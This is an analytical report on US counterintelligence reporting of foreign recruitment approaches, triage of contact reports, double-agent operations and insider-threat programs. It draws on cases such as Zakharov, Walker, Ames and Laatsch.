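Jerry Whitworth's Navy colleagues saw him monitor and copy a sensitive communications line without authorization, keep classified papers in his personal locker, and take classified material home. They assumed he was trying to keep up with his work. None of them reported him before he was arrested as a member of John Walker's spy ring, which kept operating in the meantime.

The signs in Whitworth's case were at least as easy to see as those in Pollard's, but Whitworth's colleagues had an innocent and flattering explanation for them, which may be why they did not report him. Pollard was already in trouble at work, so people may have been less inclined to give him the benefit of the doubt. Both men were arrested in 1985, two years before the Defense Department's personnel-security regulation first directed coworkers to report one another. A coworker reported Pollard without that rule,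 and the rule may not have changed the minds of Whitworth's colleagues.

Jinchao Wei was a machinist's mate with a security clearance on the amphibious assault ship USS Essex. According to the Department of Justice, a Chinese intelligence officer recruited him over social media on February 14, 2022. The officer posed as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned Chinese shipbuilder, but Wei strongly suspected early on that he was an intelligence officer. Eight days after the recruitment, Wei told a friend in the Navy that he thought he was "on the radar of a China intelligence organization."

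Wei's friend advised him to delete the contact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A U.S. Navy sailor told his friend China was asking him to spy for them*, but Wei did not. He received $12,000 over 18 months for Navy secrets, as Axios' *U.S. Navy sailor convicted of spying for China in exchange for $12,000* (2025) reports, and was arrested in August 2023. A San Diego jury convicted him in August 2025 on six of seven counts, including espionage, and acquitted him of naturalization fraud, according to Times of San Diego (2025). He was later sentenced to 200 months in prison.

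The friend's advice was sensible, since deleting the contact might have ended the approach, but it left the decision with Wei and would not have helped investigators find the officer or his other targets. Defense directive 5240.06 covers all military personnel, so the friend probably had a duty to report what Wei had said. The friend may have wanted to protect Wei, or thought that deleting the contact would be enough. A report that week would have come near the start of the scheme and might well have spared Wei most of his sentence.

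### Not recognizing the approach

Wei recognized the approach almost at once, but many targets do not. *Elicitation & Recruitment*, a brochure from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, warns that elicitation is hard to recognize and easy to deny. Guidance from DCSA (2021) adds that a personal contact's requests can seem harmless, and lists more concrete signs, such as a business contact who asks about coworkers or wants information outside the scope of a contract.

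The natural remedy is training that shows people what an approach looks like now. An employee taught to expect an embassy officer at a reception may not apply that lesson when a recruiter writes on social media.

Researchers have mostly judged such training by whether attendees like it. PERSEREC's *Foreign Intelligence Threat Awareness Programs* (1998) reviewed briefings at 31 federal agencies, using surveys of 1,401 attendees, responses from 71 briefers and observers' notes on 61 briefings. Of the attendees, 74% rated the briefers and their information above average or excellent, and the observers were almost as favorable. Attendees also said they had learned to recognize signs of foreign interest. The review concluded that the programs were generally effective.

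That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the review had no count of the reports people filed after a briefing. People can enjoy a talk about spies and still fail to recognize a spy. The review's experts also found that some materials described the threat well but did not explain how to spot or report it. Training seems to have helped Zhang, but his is a single case.

The format of the training may matter too. Participants in the 2003 focus groups disliked learning about security from a computer. The coworkers wanted groups of no more than about 15, with examples about ordinary people instead of famous spies. *Enhancing Supervisor Reporting of Behaviors of Concern* (2019), a PERSEREC literature review with expert interviews, records a similar call for training based on scenarios. These are informed opinions that neither study tested.

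PERSEREC tested small-group training on a related problem, military families' reluctance to seek mental health care. After the sessions, military spouses knew more about the available services and were more willing to use them, according to the summary in PERSEREC's list. Their own barriers to getting care did not fall significantly. If security training works the same way, it will improve people's knowledge and intentions more easily than it removes their reasons for not reporting.

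An agency could run a better test with fairly few resources by briefing some units a few months before others and comparing the contact reports from each. It would have to judge the quality of the reports as well as count them, since a frightening briefing could produce many reports of harmless contact with tourists.

### Not knowing the rule

Someone can recognize a contact as odd and still not know they have to report it. According to the Foreign Service Journal in 2005, many Foreign Service employees did not realize the duty applied to contacts inside the United States as well as abroad. In one recent case, Diplomatic Security had treated an American with dual citizenship as a foreign national, which few employees would have guessed.

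The Defense Department employees of 2003 had a different difficulty, which was knowing what to report and to whom. Their regulation called for coworkers to report information with "potentially serious security significance" and referred to 13 broad categories, including sexual behavior, finances and personal conduct. One coworker pointed out that not everybody keeps the 13 guidelines on their desk. Some did not know whether to go to their supervisor or the security office, and others did not know there was a security manager. Supervisors wanted to know what they had to report and what they could handle themselves. One proposed sorting behavior into red, yellow and green categories.

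Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of serious behaviors. They would have left out drinking and similar personal problems because they thought people would not report those anyway. Wood, Crawford and Lang followed up in 2005 with *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, which compared the overlapping policies. PERSEREC then wrote the list, had several counterintelligence agencies review and edit it, and turned it into a brochure called *Counterintelligence Reporting Essentials*, or CORE. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center still offers the brochure on its *Personnel Security* page. According to the page, people who must make a judgment call often hesitate or report nothing, so the list contains only behavior that requires "little or no speculation."

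This design is reasonable because, as HSToday notes, people acting in good faith often misread what they see, and they make more mistakes when the facts are ambiguous or secondhand. But there is no good evidence that the list has increased reporting. The 2003 study predicted that it would, and PERSEREC's summary of the follow-up gives no figures for reporting before and after the list was introduced. The drug-test results are a reason for caution, although they concern commanders and a kind of misconduct that many people do not regard as a security matter.

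Short lists also tend to grow. A later pamphlet, the Defense Security Service's *Reporting the Threat*, contains 34 items under seven headings, from password cracking to unexplained expensive purchases. Most concern computers and documents. The only item under "suspicious contacts" is a request for information that makes the employee suspicious, so the employee still has to make the difficult judgment.

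A list of unambiguous behavior is more useful to someone who sees a colleague removing classified papers than to the target of a recruitment, because recruiters deliberately keep the early stages ambiguous. A list for targets would work better if it named circumstances they can check without deciding whether anyone is a spy. The Army's rule about offers of consulting work partly does this.

### Loyalty

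People who know the rule may still refuse to inform on a colleague. In a 2001 paper that Wood and Marshall-Mies summarize, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin argued that people learn from childhood to despise informers and that no directive will overcome this. He thought it unreasonable to expect people to report coworkers' private conduct, but made an exception for egregious security breaches. Robert Giacalone, who reviewed a separate body of research for the same project, also expected few reports but thought that clearer rules and training could raise the number slightly.

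The civil service survey fits both views. Witnesses reported most of the bribery they saw but only about a third of the petty self-dealing, so people seem to set loyalty aside when the offense is serious enough. Sarbin's argument is strongest where the government asks people to report a friend's drinking because it might one day lead to spying. Such requests could even make employees less willing to report serious matters, if they come to see the security office as a threat to their friends.

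One remedy is to make reporting a way to get the person help. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, said in a prison interview that if someone had told his supervisor he was struggling, it would have stopped him "at least for a while." That is a prisoner's hindsight, but it is more persuasive to a friend than a reminder about regulations. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service pamphlet *Espionage* similarly tells people never to feel that they are betraying a trust when they report a concern.

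Such assurances are convincing only if help usually follows. Managers in the 2003 interviews said that security offices and employee assistance programs sometimes competed, and that nobody could say whether a person would keep their clearance during treatment. In a 2019 study, PERSEREC looked at a British set of assessment tools that let supervisors raise a concern before it becomes a case. It judged the tools unsuitable for the whole cleared workforce but an excellent model for people in high-risk positions.

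Loyalty can also discourage contact reports, because the target may have grown fond of the recruiter, as Zhang did. Rules based on the contact's identity help here. If everyone must report close foreign friends, reporting one is not an accusation, and the target can do it without thinking badly of the friend.

### Fear of the consequences

In the 2003 focus groups, participants feared harming a colleague and being found out as the source. One supervisor joked that with the security office "it's the death penalty," while the personnel department had a range of milder punishments. Coworkers complained that they never learned what became of a report. Another supervisor forced herself to tell an investigator that a woman she knew should not hold a clearance. The investigator dismissed the concern, and the woman had a breakdown soon after. The supervisor said she would think two or three times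 before doing anything like it again.

Fear of reprisal is often realistic. In the 1992 civil service survey, two-fifths of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation or threats of it. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that only security managers know who made a report, and that they at least acknowledge it and, where appropriate, tell the person the outcome. Some experts in PERSEREC's 2019 study preferred to hold people more accountable for not reporting. But harsher sanctions can backfire with frightened people, as they did with the anxious engineer in the earlier model. People who fear for their own clearance or have something to confess also need the incentives and leniency discussed earlier.

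The evidence that protecting people who report increases reporting is stronger than the evidence for training or lists, though it comes from outside security. Among federal employees who had seen serious fraud, waste or abuse, the share who reported it rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992. The survey report attributed part of the rise to the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Some agencies had also begun to encourage employees to point out problems, so the law's own effect is unknown. If the law did increase reporting, it may have done so without ending retaliation, because people believed someone would take their side.

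## What happens after a report is made

Most contact reports describe something harmless, and a report from the early stages of a recruitment may look the same. The officials who receive the reports have to decide which ones to investigate, a task known as triage. If they do it badly, they may dismiss a report of a real recruitment attempt, or spend so long on harmless reports that they investigate it too late.

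### From the security officer to the FBI

In a defense company, the facility security officer records what the employee reports. MathCraft sells record-keeping software to these officers, and its *FSO Tip of the Month* lists four things the software stores: who filed the report, the date, the contact's name if known, and "contextual information." A recruiter's phone number or payment account would presumably go in the last field. Such details can link two reports about the same recruiter even if he used different names, but they are harder for a computer to match when they appear in the middle of a paragraph. Other companies may keep better records.

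The security officer then passes on the contacts that seem to matter. DSS's *Reporting Suspicious Contacts*, guidance from DCSA's predecessor, told security officers to send a form to their local industrial security representative or to a field counterintelligence specialist. Unlike the company, the agency can compare the form with reports from elsewhere. Matthew Redding, DCSA's assistant director of industrial security, says in Vergun (2025), *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, that the results go into an annual threat report, which identifies the technologies, companies and people most at risk. Other intelligence agencies also use the threat report. So a report from a company can help warn others even if nobody investigates it.

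The FBI is mainly responsible for investigating suspected espionage inside the United States, although the military services investigate many cases involving their own people. A 1994 law requires agencies to tell the FBI immediately of any sign that someone may have disclosed classified information to a foreign power. A report from a target who disclosed nothing does not clearly trigger that law, so sending it to the FBI is more a matter of judgment. William Webster, then the FBI's director, said in *Webster Says Zakharov Should Have Had Spy Trial* that the bureau routinely tells the State Department before arresting a foreign intelligence officer and asks whether it has foreign policy objections.

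The employee who made the report may hear nothing more. The DSS guidance doesn't mention a reply, and coworkers in the 2003 focus groups complained about hearing nothing back. Investigators have good reason to keep a case secret, especially if the recruiter is still writing to the employee. But they could at least confirm that someone has read the report and tell the employee whether to answer the next message. Without instructions, the employee may break off a contact that investigators wanted to watch, or keep replying without protection.

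### How many reports arrive

The latest official figures come from two speeches in August 2025. David Cattler, DCSA's director, said the agency had received over 32,000 suspicious contact reports the previous year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to *DCSA Director* (Joyce, 2025). Redding put the numbers at 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 "credible reports of enemy activity." By these figures, roughly 9% to 17% of reports merit attention, though "serious" and "credible" may not mean the same thing.

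Neither official said how many reports led to an investigation or an operation. Redding said that the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, or about 730 a year. But a case can begin with a wiretap, a defector or a foreign government's tip, so we can't tell from this figure what happened to the 30,000 contacts. The closest available figure is several years old. FedScoop's *Counterintelligence programs a new trend for private defense firms* reports that DSS received 34,213 suspicious contact reports in one year and identified 989 possible collectors for investigation, or about one for every 35 reports. Some of those people had probably approached several employees, so the proportion of useful reports could well have been higher.

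It is hard to tell whether approaches are increasing. DCSA received nearly 24,000 reports in fiscal 2021, according to HSToday, which is well below the more recent 32,000, but the older DSS total was higher than either. DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* counts only 6,026 for fiscal 2018. It includes a report only if there was at least an even chance that someone had tried to get protected information or to compromise an employee, so its count seems more comparable to the 3,000 to 5,000 serious or credible reports of 2025 than to the 32,000.

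Companies also screen out a great deal before reporting to DCSA. Cattler mentioned a large defense contractor that deals with 65,000 phishing attempts a month, twice the number of reports the agency receives in a year. If every company forwarded every suspicious email, the agency could not find the contact reports among them.

### One million clearance holders

Most of the reports that reach an investigator will be harmless, even if the triage is good. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000,000 clearance holders. Foreign recruiters are cultivating 100 of them, and 60 of those 100 report it. If 2% of everyone else report a harmless contact, that adds about 20,000 reports. Before any triage, only about one report in 330 concerns an actual recruitment attempt.

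Now suppose that triage flags 90% of the real cases and 5% of the harmless ones. Investigators then receive 54 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 5% of the flagged reports are real. Because triage is 18 times as likely to flag a real case as a harmless one, it improves the odds 18-fold, from 60 against 20,000 to 54 against 1,000. The odds remain poor because so few of the original reports were real.

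The table shows what happens if one thing about the example changes.

| Version of the example | Flagged reports | Real cases among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1,054 | 54 | 5% |
| Half as many harmless reports | 554 | 54 | 10% |
| Triage flags 1% of harmless reports instead of 5% | 254 | 54 | 21% |
| 90 targets report instead of 60 | 1,081 | 81 | 7% |

The table gives some support to Sean Bigley's worry about the volume of SEAD 3 reports. Halving the number of harmless reports improves the percentage, but better triage improves it more. Persuading more targets to report hardly improves the percentage, but it is the only change in the table that uncovers more recruitments, 81 instead of 54. An agency that judges its program by the share of reports that prove important would miss this benefit.

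A false alarm does less harm here than in a search for disloyal employees, because the suspicion falls on the contact and the employee who reported it has followed the rules. The harm grows if investigators treat that employee as a suspect. If other employees hear about it and only 40 of the 100 targets report, investigators will find 36 real cases through triage, a third fewer than before.

### Matching reports about the same recruiter

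The example so far treats each report separately. Suppose instead that the 100 targets belong to 20 recruiters, each cultivating five people. If each target still has a 60% chance of reporting and decides independently, a recruiter has about a 91% chance of drawing at least two reports. About 58 of the 60 real reports then concern a recruiter whom another target has also reported.

Harmless reports rarely match another report, because most people have different foreign friends. But two engineers might both report the same sociable professor, so suppose 400 of the 20,000 harmless reports have a match. Applying the same triage only to matched reports would flag 52 real cases and 20 harmless ones, so 72% of the flagged reports would be real instead of 5%. If each flagged report takes 40 hours to check, checking the original 1,054 would take about 42,000 hours, or 780 for each real case. Checking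 the 72 matched reports would take fewer than 2,900 hours, or about 55 for each real case.

Matching can also help investigators find the 40 targets who said nothing. On average, about 33 of them are in contact with a recruiter whom at least two other people have reported. If investigators can trace those recruiters' messages or payments, they may find these targets.

A careful recruiter makes matching harder by giving each target a different name and email address. If analysts recognize only half of the matches, the flagged reports with a recognized match include 26 real cases and 20 harmless ones, so 57% are still real. But another 28 real cases are then among about 1,000 flagged reports without a recognized match, of which fewer than 3% are real. Discarding reports without a match would therefore be a mistake. A match is a good reason to investigate a report first, but a later report may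 match an earlier one if somebody has kept the earlier one in a form that a computer can search.

Somebody also has to see all the reports. If a recruiter writes to one engineer at each of five companies, no company's security officer sees more than one report. The same recruiter may also be writing to a soldier, who reports to the Army, and a diplomat, who reports to the State Department. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in April 2026 that DCSA's computer system lacked the analytic tools to identify risks and regional trends easily. This is a concern, although the audit covered DCSA's oversight of contractors and may not apply to its handling of contact reports.

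### Double agents

Investigators who believe a report can tell the employee to stop replying. If they want to learn more, they can ask the employee to continue as a double agent, handing over government-approved material and describing each meeting afterward. The recruiter's questions show what the foreign service wants and sometimes what it already knows. The arrangements for meetings and payments show how the service operates and may lead investigators to other recruits. The operation can also produce evidence for a prosecution or pass false information to the foreign service.

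The best-known success is Britain's during the Second World War. According to *OSS Double Agent Operations*, British intelligence claimed to have run and controlled the whole German espionage system in Britain, and double agents later contributed to several deceptions of the German forces. Few peacetime services can hope for that, because a foreign service with an embassy in the country has many other ways to check what one agent tells it.

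In *Observations on the Double Agent*, a once-secret article in a CIA journal, Begoum calls directing even one double agent "a time-consuming and tricky undertaking." Begoum thought that ordinary competence might be enough for a service with legal control over its double agents, but that services working abroad needed more. The FBI is in the easier position when the double agent is an American employee in an American city.

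Much of the work goes into making the double agent believable. A recruiter who pays for a year and receives nothing of value will become suspicious, so the government has to give away some real information. Someone has to judge how much harm releasing each document would do. The officers also have to watch for signs that their double agent is really working for the other side or has begun to like the recruiter's money. The recruiter can still approach other people during the operation, so a long operation is hard to justify unless investigators can watch those approaches too.

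Working as a double agent can be a considerable strain. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* is based on interviews with "M.," who became a double agent for the Dutch security service in the 1960s. He wanted trust and gratitude from his handlers more than an agreement about money. The Dutch service refused to release its files on the operation, so only his account of how his handlers treated him is available. Still, someone who came forward out of duty might reasonably expect more than a fee, and an agency that is curt with such people will find it harder to keep them working for years.

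When the target of a recruitment approach reports it, the FBI doesn't have to search for a double agent or explain to a suspicious foreign officer why a stranger has turned up. Without a report, counterintelligence officers who want a double agent have to plant one, a tactic called a dangle. *Two Tales of Dangled Double Agents* (1986), a LIFE magazine feature, describes an FBI operation code-named Jagwire. Bill O'Keefe, an FBI agent, had noticed that the Soviet Military Office in Washington readily accepted Americans who walked in with secrets to sell. He decided to send in a civilian, which the bureau had never tried against the Soviets, but he had trouble finding a suitable person. The operation ended in Maryland in April 1983, when FBI agents arrested a Soviet military attaché, Lieutenant Colonel Yevgeny Barmyantsev, as he collected a garbage bag of documents.

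### Gennadi Zakharov

That same month, Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist in New York who worked for the United Nations, approached a student at Queens College. American counterintelligence agents had presumed he was a spy since he arrived in December 1982. The Los Angeles Times' *Mutual Suspicions* quotes an official who called him an "eager beaver" and said the FBI had learned of several of his approaches. Zakharov told the student, an immigrant from Guyana who was studying computer science, that he was researching robotics and would pay for help.

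The student told the FBI at once, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Spying Suspect Held Without Bail*. He had no secrets to protect and did not have a clearance holder's duty to report. The work was not very alarming, since Zakharov wanted unclassified computer data, though the student supplied much of it by stealing microfiches from libraries. Zakharov paid him at their second meeting, before he had delivered anything.

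*Zakharov Indicted in N.Y. On Charges of Espionage* (Pincus, 1986) gives the fullest chronology. For nearly two years the student sold Zakharov library material. Zakharov paid for his résumé and urged him to find a job at a high-technology company. In March 1985 Zakharov began to train him in secret meetings and deliveries, and the FBI started recording their conversations with a hidden microphone. That September the student joined a firm in Queens that made components for military engines and radars, and Zakharov began asking for the firm's documents. In May 1986, on a subway platform, the two made a written agreement that the student would supply classified information for 10 years and be paid according to its quantity and quality.

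According to the FBI, nothing illegal passed between Zakharov and the student until August, when the bureau gave the student three documents with low classifications. On August 23, Zakharov opened the envelope on another subway platform and looked through it, and agents arrested him moments later. The FBI had waited more than three years, but it could not wait any longer because Soviet officers without diplomatic immunity often handed a compromised source to a colleague who had it. After such a handover, the bureau would have lost its chance to prosecute.

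The FBI informed senior State Department officials, intelligence chiefs and the chairmen of both congressional intelligence committees about the planned arrest, and the president's national security adviser approved it. They still misjudged the consequences, and a week later the KGB seized Nicholas Daniloff, an American reporter in Moscow. Officials said they had never imagined the Soviets would seize a journalist, although the Soviets had arrested an American businessman in 1978, three weeks after a similar spy case. The United States expelled 25 Soviet diplomats from New York, and a planned summit between Reagan and Gorbachev was in doubt.

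The impasse lasted a month. *The Impasse Ends*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a four-minute hearing at which Zakharov pleaded no contest and received five years' probation, on condition that he leave the country within 24 hours. According to the Los Angeles Times, New York magazine later named the student as Leakh Bhoge and said the FBI had paid him $20,000.

Zakharov had only four months left in his UN posting, so the arrest removed him only a little early, and it caused a diplomatic crisis. The operation's main benefit came before the arrest, because Zakharov spent more than three years putting money and effort into a student who reported everything to the FBI. The only secrets he obtained were three documents that he held for a few moments, and the FBI learned how he trained a recruit. Whether the operation justified the crisis is debatable, but the handling of the student's report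 was a clear success.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames met Soviet officials as part of his job at the CIA, so the agency knew about contacts that he would otherwise have had to hide. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he began helping a CIA office look for Soviet sources in Washington in 1984, and met one Soviet official to judge whether he might become a source. In 1985 the CIA and FBI authorized further meetings with a Soviet official. That spring Ames volunteered to spy for the KGB, and the authorized meetings gave him cover. He stopped filing reports on them, and no one got him to resume.

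The CIA and FBI could easily have noticed this lapse by counting the reports, because they had approved the meetings. But Ames had a history of late and missing reports. In New York in the late 1970s, his supervisors complained that his contact reports were late. In Mexico City he began a romance with Rosario Casas Dupuy, a Colombian diplomat who was also a paid CIA source, and never reported it as the rules required. Some of his colleagues knew and did nothing. After his arrest, the CIA Inspector General's investigators reviewed his career and found that he had failed to file contact reports, financial accounts and travel requests "on time or at all." Supervisors had attributed this to sloppiness in an officer whose career had stalled.

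In 1985 and 1986 the CIA lost nearly all its Soviet sources, many of whom were executed. It formed a small team in 1986 to find out why, but by 1988 the team's members had largely turned to other work. In late 1989 a CIA employee told the team that Ames seemed to have come into a lot of money. He had paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000.

An officer began to examine Ames's finances and found several large cash transactions, which the team did not consider especially significant. The Office of Security then did a thorough background investigation, which raised more questions about his spending. But nobody gave the results to the polygraph examiners who tested him in 1991, and he passed. In March 1992 the team decided to finish the financial inquiry. That August it compared his bank deposits with the dates of the meetings authorized in 1985 and found that they matched.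 The FBI arrested him in February 1994, more than four years after the employee's report.

Unexplained wealth is weak evidence by itself, for the same reason that a single contact report is. Suppose that half of all spies and 2% of other people have it. Among 1,000,000 clearance holders, 100 of them spies, only about 0.25% of those with unexplained wealth would be spies. But Ames was also one of a limited number of people with access to all the lost cases. If 200 people had such access and one was a spy, anyone in that group with unexplained wealth would have about an 11% chance of being the spy, which is enough to justify examining their bank records. The inspector general similarly concluded that Ames's access, money and poor performance together "should have made him stand out."

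The inspector general blamed the delay on management more than on the officers who did the searching. The investigation had too few people, and the CIA's counterintelligence and security offices did not fully share what they knew. It progressed after 1991, when two CIA officers and two from the FBI began working on it in earnest. In its *Oversight Over Intelligence Activities* (1995), the Senate committee credited the case with prompting the most significant counterintelligence legislation Congress had ever passed. That legislation includes the duty to tell the FBI immediately about possible disclosures.

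### John Walker

John Walker, who ran the spy ring to which Jerry Whitworth belonged, had been selling Navy codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years when his former wife reported him. Barbara Walker had known for most of that time. She had been drinking when an FBI agent in Massachusetts interviewed her in November 1984. Her story sounded like an embittered woman's revenge, and the FBI filed it away.

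The report on Walker reached the FBI office in Norfolk, Virginia, where he lived, only months later, after a supervisor in Boston went through inactive files. The Norfolk agents took it seriously. Walker had tried to recruit his daughter Laura while she was in the Army, and she supported her mother's account. The FBI tapped his telephone and arrested him in May 1985, after he had left a bag of documents for the Soviets by a road in Maryland. According to Herbig, outrage over the case led to the creation of PERSEREC.

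The agent's doubts were understandable but unreliable. A former wife may well be angry, but former spouses were among the most informative people in the reinvestigation interviews. An interviewer who distrusts a source can still look for details to check. Barbara Walker could describe trips and payments, some of which would have left records.

### Why Zakharov's case went better

| Case | First report | When investigators pursued it seriously | Arrest |
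|---|---|---|---|
| Zakharov | April 1983 | At once | August 1986 |
| Walker | November 1984 | Early 1985 | May 1985 |
| Ames | Late 1989 | 1991–1992 | February 1994 |

The time from report to arrest is a misleading measure of the harm done in between. The FBI took about 40 months to arrest Zakharov and only six to arrest Walker, but it controlled what Zakharov received throughout, whereas Walker and Ames were free to pass real secrets while officials hesitated. The months lost in Walker's case did limited damage compared with the years before his wife came forward. In Ames's case, the lost months added to a delay of several years during which the CIA already knew that something was badly wrong.

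The response to each report depended heavily on whom it accused. Agents already thought Zakharov was a spy, so the student's report confirmed what they expected. The other two reports accused Walker and Ames, Americans who had held clearances for decades. Investigators were right to want more evidence against them, but they were slow to seek it. In the Zakharov case, the student could gather more evidence himself by meeting Zakharov again. Checking the reports on Walker and Ames required someone with both the time and the responsibility to tap a telephone or obtain bank records.

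A supervisor recovered Barbara Walker's report by going back through old files. Any agency could schedule such reviews. In the example of 1,000,000 clearance holders, triage wrongly files away six of the 60 real reports. Searching the files for the recruiter named in each new report would probably recover most of them.

The three reports came from a student, a former wife and a colleague who noticed an expensive house, and none was a clearance holder's account of a foreign approach. They are evidence of how agencies handle reports, but not much evidence of whether the duty to report contacts brings in the right reports. The three cases are also known because they ended in arrests. If the supervisor in Boston had not looked through the old files, Barbara Walker's report might have stayed there, and nobody can tell how many others have. Some successes are equally hard to see. When an engineer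 reports an odd offer on the first day, a security officer may just advise her to ignore it, the recruiter gives up, and her report stays in a file too.

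## Insider-threat programs and what they catch without a report

A duty to report recruitment approaches does little about people who accept them, because they would have to confess. Volunteers, who outnumber recruits among known American spies, have no approach to report. Coworkers sometimes notice something, but they seldom report one another. Agencies therefore also need checks that work when no one reports anything. Since 2011 the US government has required agencies to combine several such checks in an insider-threat program, a system for preventing and detecting harm by people with authorized access.

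### Executive Order 13587

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks began publishing documents that Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, had copied from a classified network. The order applies to every agency that operates or uses classified networks. It also set up a task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence to write minimum standards, which the White House issued in November 2012. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains both texts. The standards cover harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly," so they apply to both deliberate spies and freelancers who don't know who their client is.

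Each agency head must first name a senior official to run the program. This official sets the agency's policy, oversees how records are handled, and submits a yearly report on progress, resources and risks. The official can notice when one office lacks information that another has, as happened before Aldrich Ames's polygraph test. But the official can only recommend a budget, and agencies assess much of their own performance.

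The National Insider Threat Task Force has also independently assessed more than 97 departments and agencies against 26 standards, according to its *Insider Threat Guide* (2024). These assessments mainly check that the parts of a program exist, so an agency could meet all 26 standards and still miss a spy.

### Pooled records

The standards require an agency's security, counterintelligence, computer and personnel offices to share their files with the program's staff. The files include door records, travel records, foreign contact reports, financial disclosures, print logs, payroll records, disciplinary files and requests to take outside work.

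Most of these records reveal little on their own, but they can contradict each other. Suppose an engineer reports a vacation in Singapore and no foreign contacts, and never asks permission for outside work. If her next financial disclosure lists consulting income from a Singapore firm, comparing the four records gives the agency a reason to talk to her.

The travel records, contact reports, work requests and financial disclosures all depend on what the engineer chooses to reveal. A careful spy would leave the income off the form. Records that come from other people also have gaps, as PERSEREC found with drug tests.

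### Monitoring of computer use

Agencies must be able to monitor what people do on all classified networks, usually with software that flags unusual activity. Cleared employees sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor them and use the results against them in court. The logs can show someone downloading far more than usual, printing late at night or reading about subjects unrelated to their job.

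Such logs may have helped in the case of Abraham Lemma, an IT contractor who worked at the State Department and two other agencies. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to spy for Ethiopia, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). After the FBI arrested him in 2023, the State Department said it had found signs of his activity during an internal security review. It had begun the review because of someone else's leak, which suggests the evidence had been available for a while before anyone looked.

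Monitoring is much weaker against people who carry information out on paper or memorize it. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who took information or other resources from the Defense Department, all arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. Of the 45 whose method is known, 24 carried the material out in a bag or under their clothes, 10 memorized it, and only 10 used email or fax. Some of these cases predate modern networks, so the share of electronic theft may be higher now.

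Jaros and colleagues recommended fewer places to print and random physical inspections. A government commission proposed in 1985 that bags at defense installations be subject to search, but the Defense Department never adopted the idea, presumably because of the crowds at places like the Pentagon, which more than 25,000 people enter and leave every day. Random searches could be less disruptive. If guards searched a random 2% of the people leaving, someone who carried out documents on 50 days would have about a 64% chance of being searched at least once (1 − 0.98^50). Searches limited to bags would still miss papers hidden in clothing, such as in a sock.

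### Continuous vetting

Continuous vetting is the automated checking of government and public records, such as criminal and financial records, for as long as a person holds a clearance. It has largely replaced the reinvestigations once done every few years. DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*, a government progress report.

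The main advantage of continuous vetting is speed. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder, issued over an incident the day before. The person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away.

Espionage leaves fewer traces in such records. Money was a motive for 40 of the 83 people in the exfiltration study, but only 21 had shown any of the financial problems that count against a clearance. Jaros and colleagues concluded that most of those who wanted money were greedy rather than in debt. A credit file does not show greed, and it probably wouldn't show a few hundred dollars in cryptocurrency from a fake consultancy.

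Ending reinvestigations may also reduce self-reporting, since people often reported their own problems when a reinvestigation was approaching. Some pressure to report will remain, because contractors will still have to complete a questionnaire every five years, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a job board's summary of the reforms.

The same summary gives about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people per quarter. ExecutiveGov reports that about 948,000 industry employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of all enrollees. ClearanceJobs gives 984,000, so one of them may have swapped two digits. If the alert rate applies to everyone enrolled, DCSA must handle around 43,000 new alerts each quarter, and very few are likely to involve spying.

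*QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* includes an official statistic on the share of alerts that were "not previously known from self or third-party reporting." This measures how much goes unreported despite the rules, at least for matters, such as arrests, that appear in databases. It doesn't measure unreported recruitment approaches, because no database lists them.

### Interviews and polygraphs

An interview lets an investigator ask about things that no record contains. Some agencies, including the CIA, also use a polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks about espionage, leaks and unreported foreign contacts. Much of what examiners learn comes from admissions, because people who believe the machine will expose them may explain themselves first.

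Polygraph readings themselves are a poor guide to who is a spy. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A fairly accurate test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If the test were set to fail only about 40 innocent people, it would miss eight of the 10 spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees.

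Passing a polygraph test can also do harm if it reassures investigators, as may have happened with Ames in 1991. It seems best to treat the test as an occasion for an interview and to check any admissions against other records.

### The analysis team

The last part of the program is a team that brings all this together. The standards require its members to be trained in counterintelligence, privacy law and the rules on when to tell the FBI. Members must also document each case and what they did about it.

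A good team can find connections that no single check would reveal, such as the match between Ames's bank deposits and his meetings with Soviet officials. The team also creates a new risk, because its members, and technicians such as Nathan Laatsch, can see who is under suspicion and how the monitoring works.

### Nathan Laatsch

Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019 and worked as an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division, with a Top Secret clearance. *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made* (Anderson, 2025) reports that his duties included enabling the monitoring of people on the agency's systems, some of whom were under secret investigation.

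In March 2025 he emailed a foreign government he considered friendly, offering classified information because he objected to the Trump administration. News reports identify the country as Germany. Law&Crime's *Intelligence worker unhappy with Trump admin tried to share classified info* quotes his claim to have "intimate knowledge of how DIA tracks and monitors user activity." He attached photographs of two identification cards with his name and face blacked out. The recipient alerted the United States, and the FBI identified him from details he had left visible on one of the cards.

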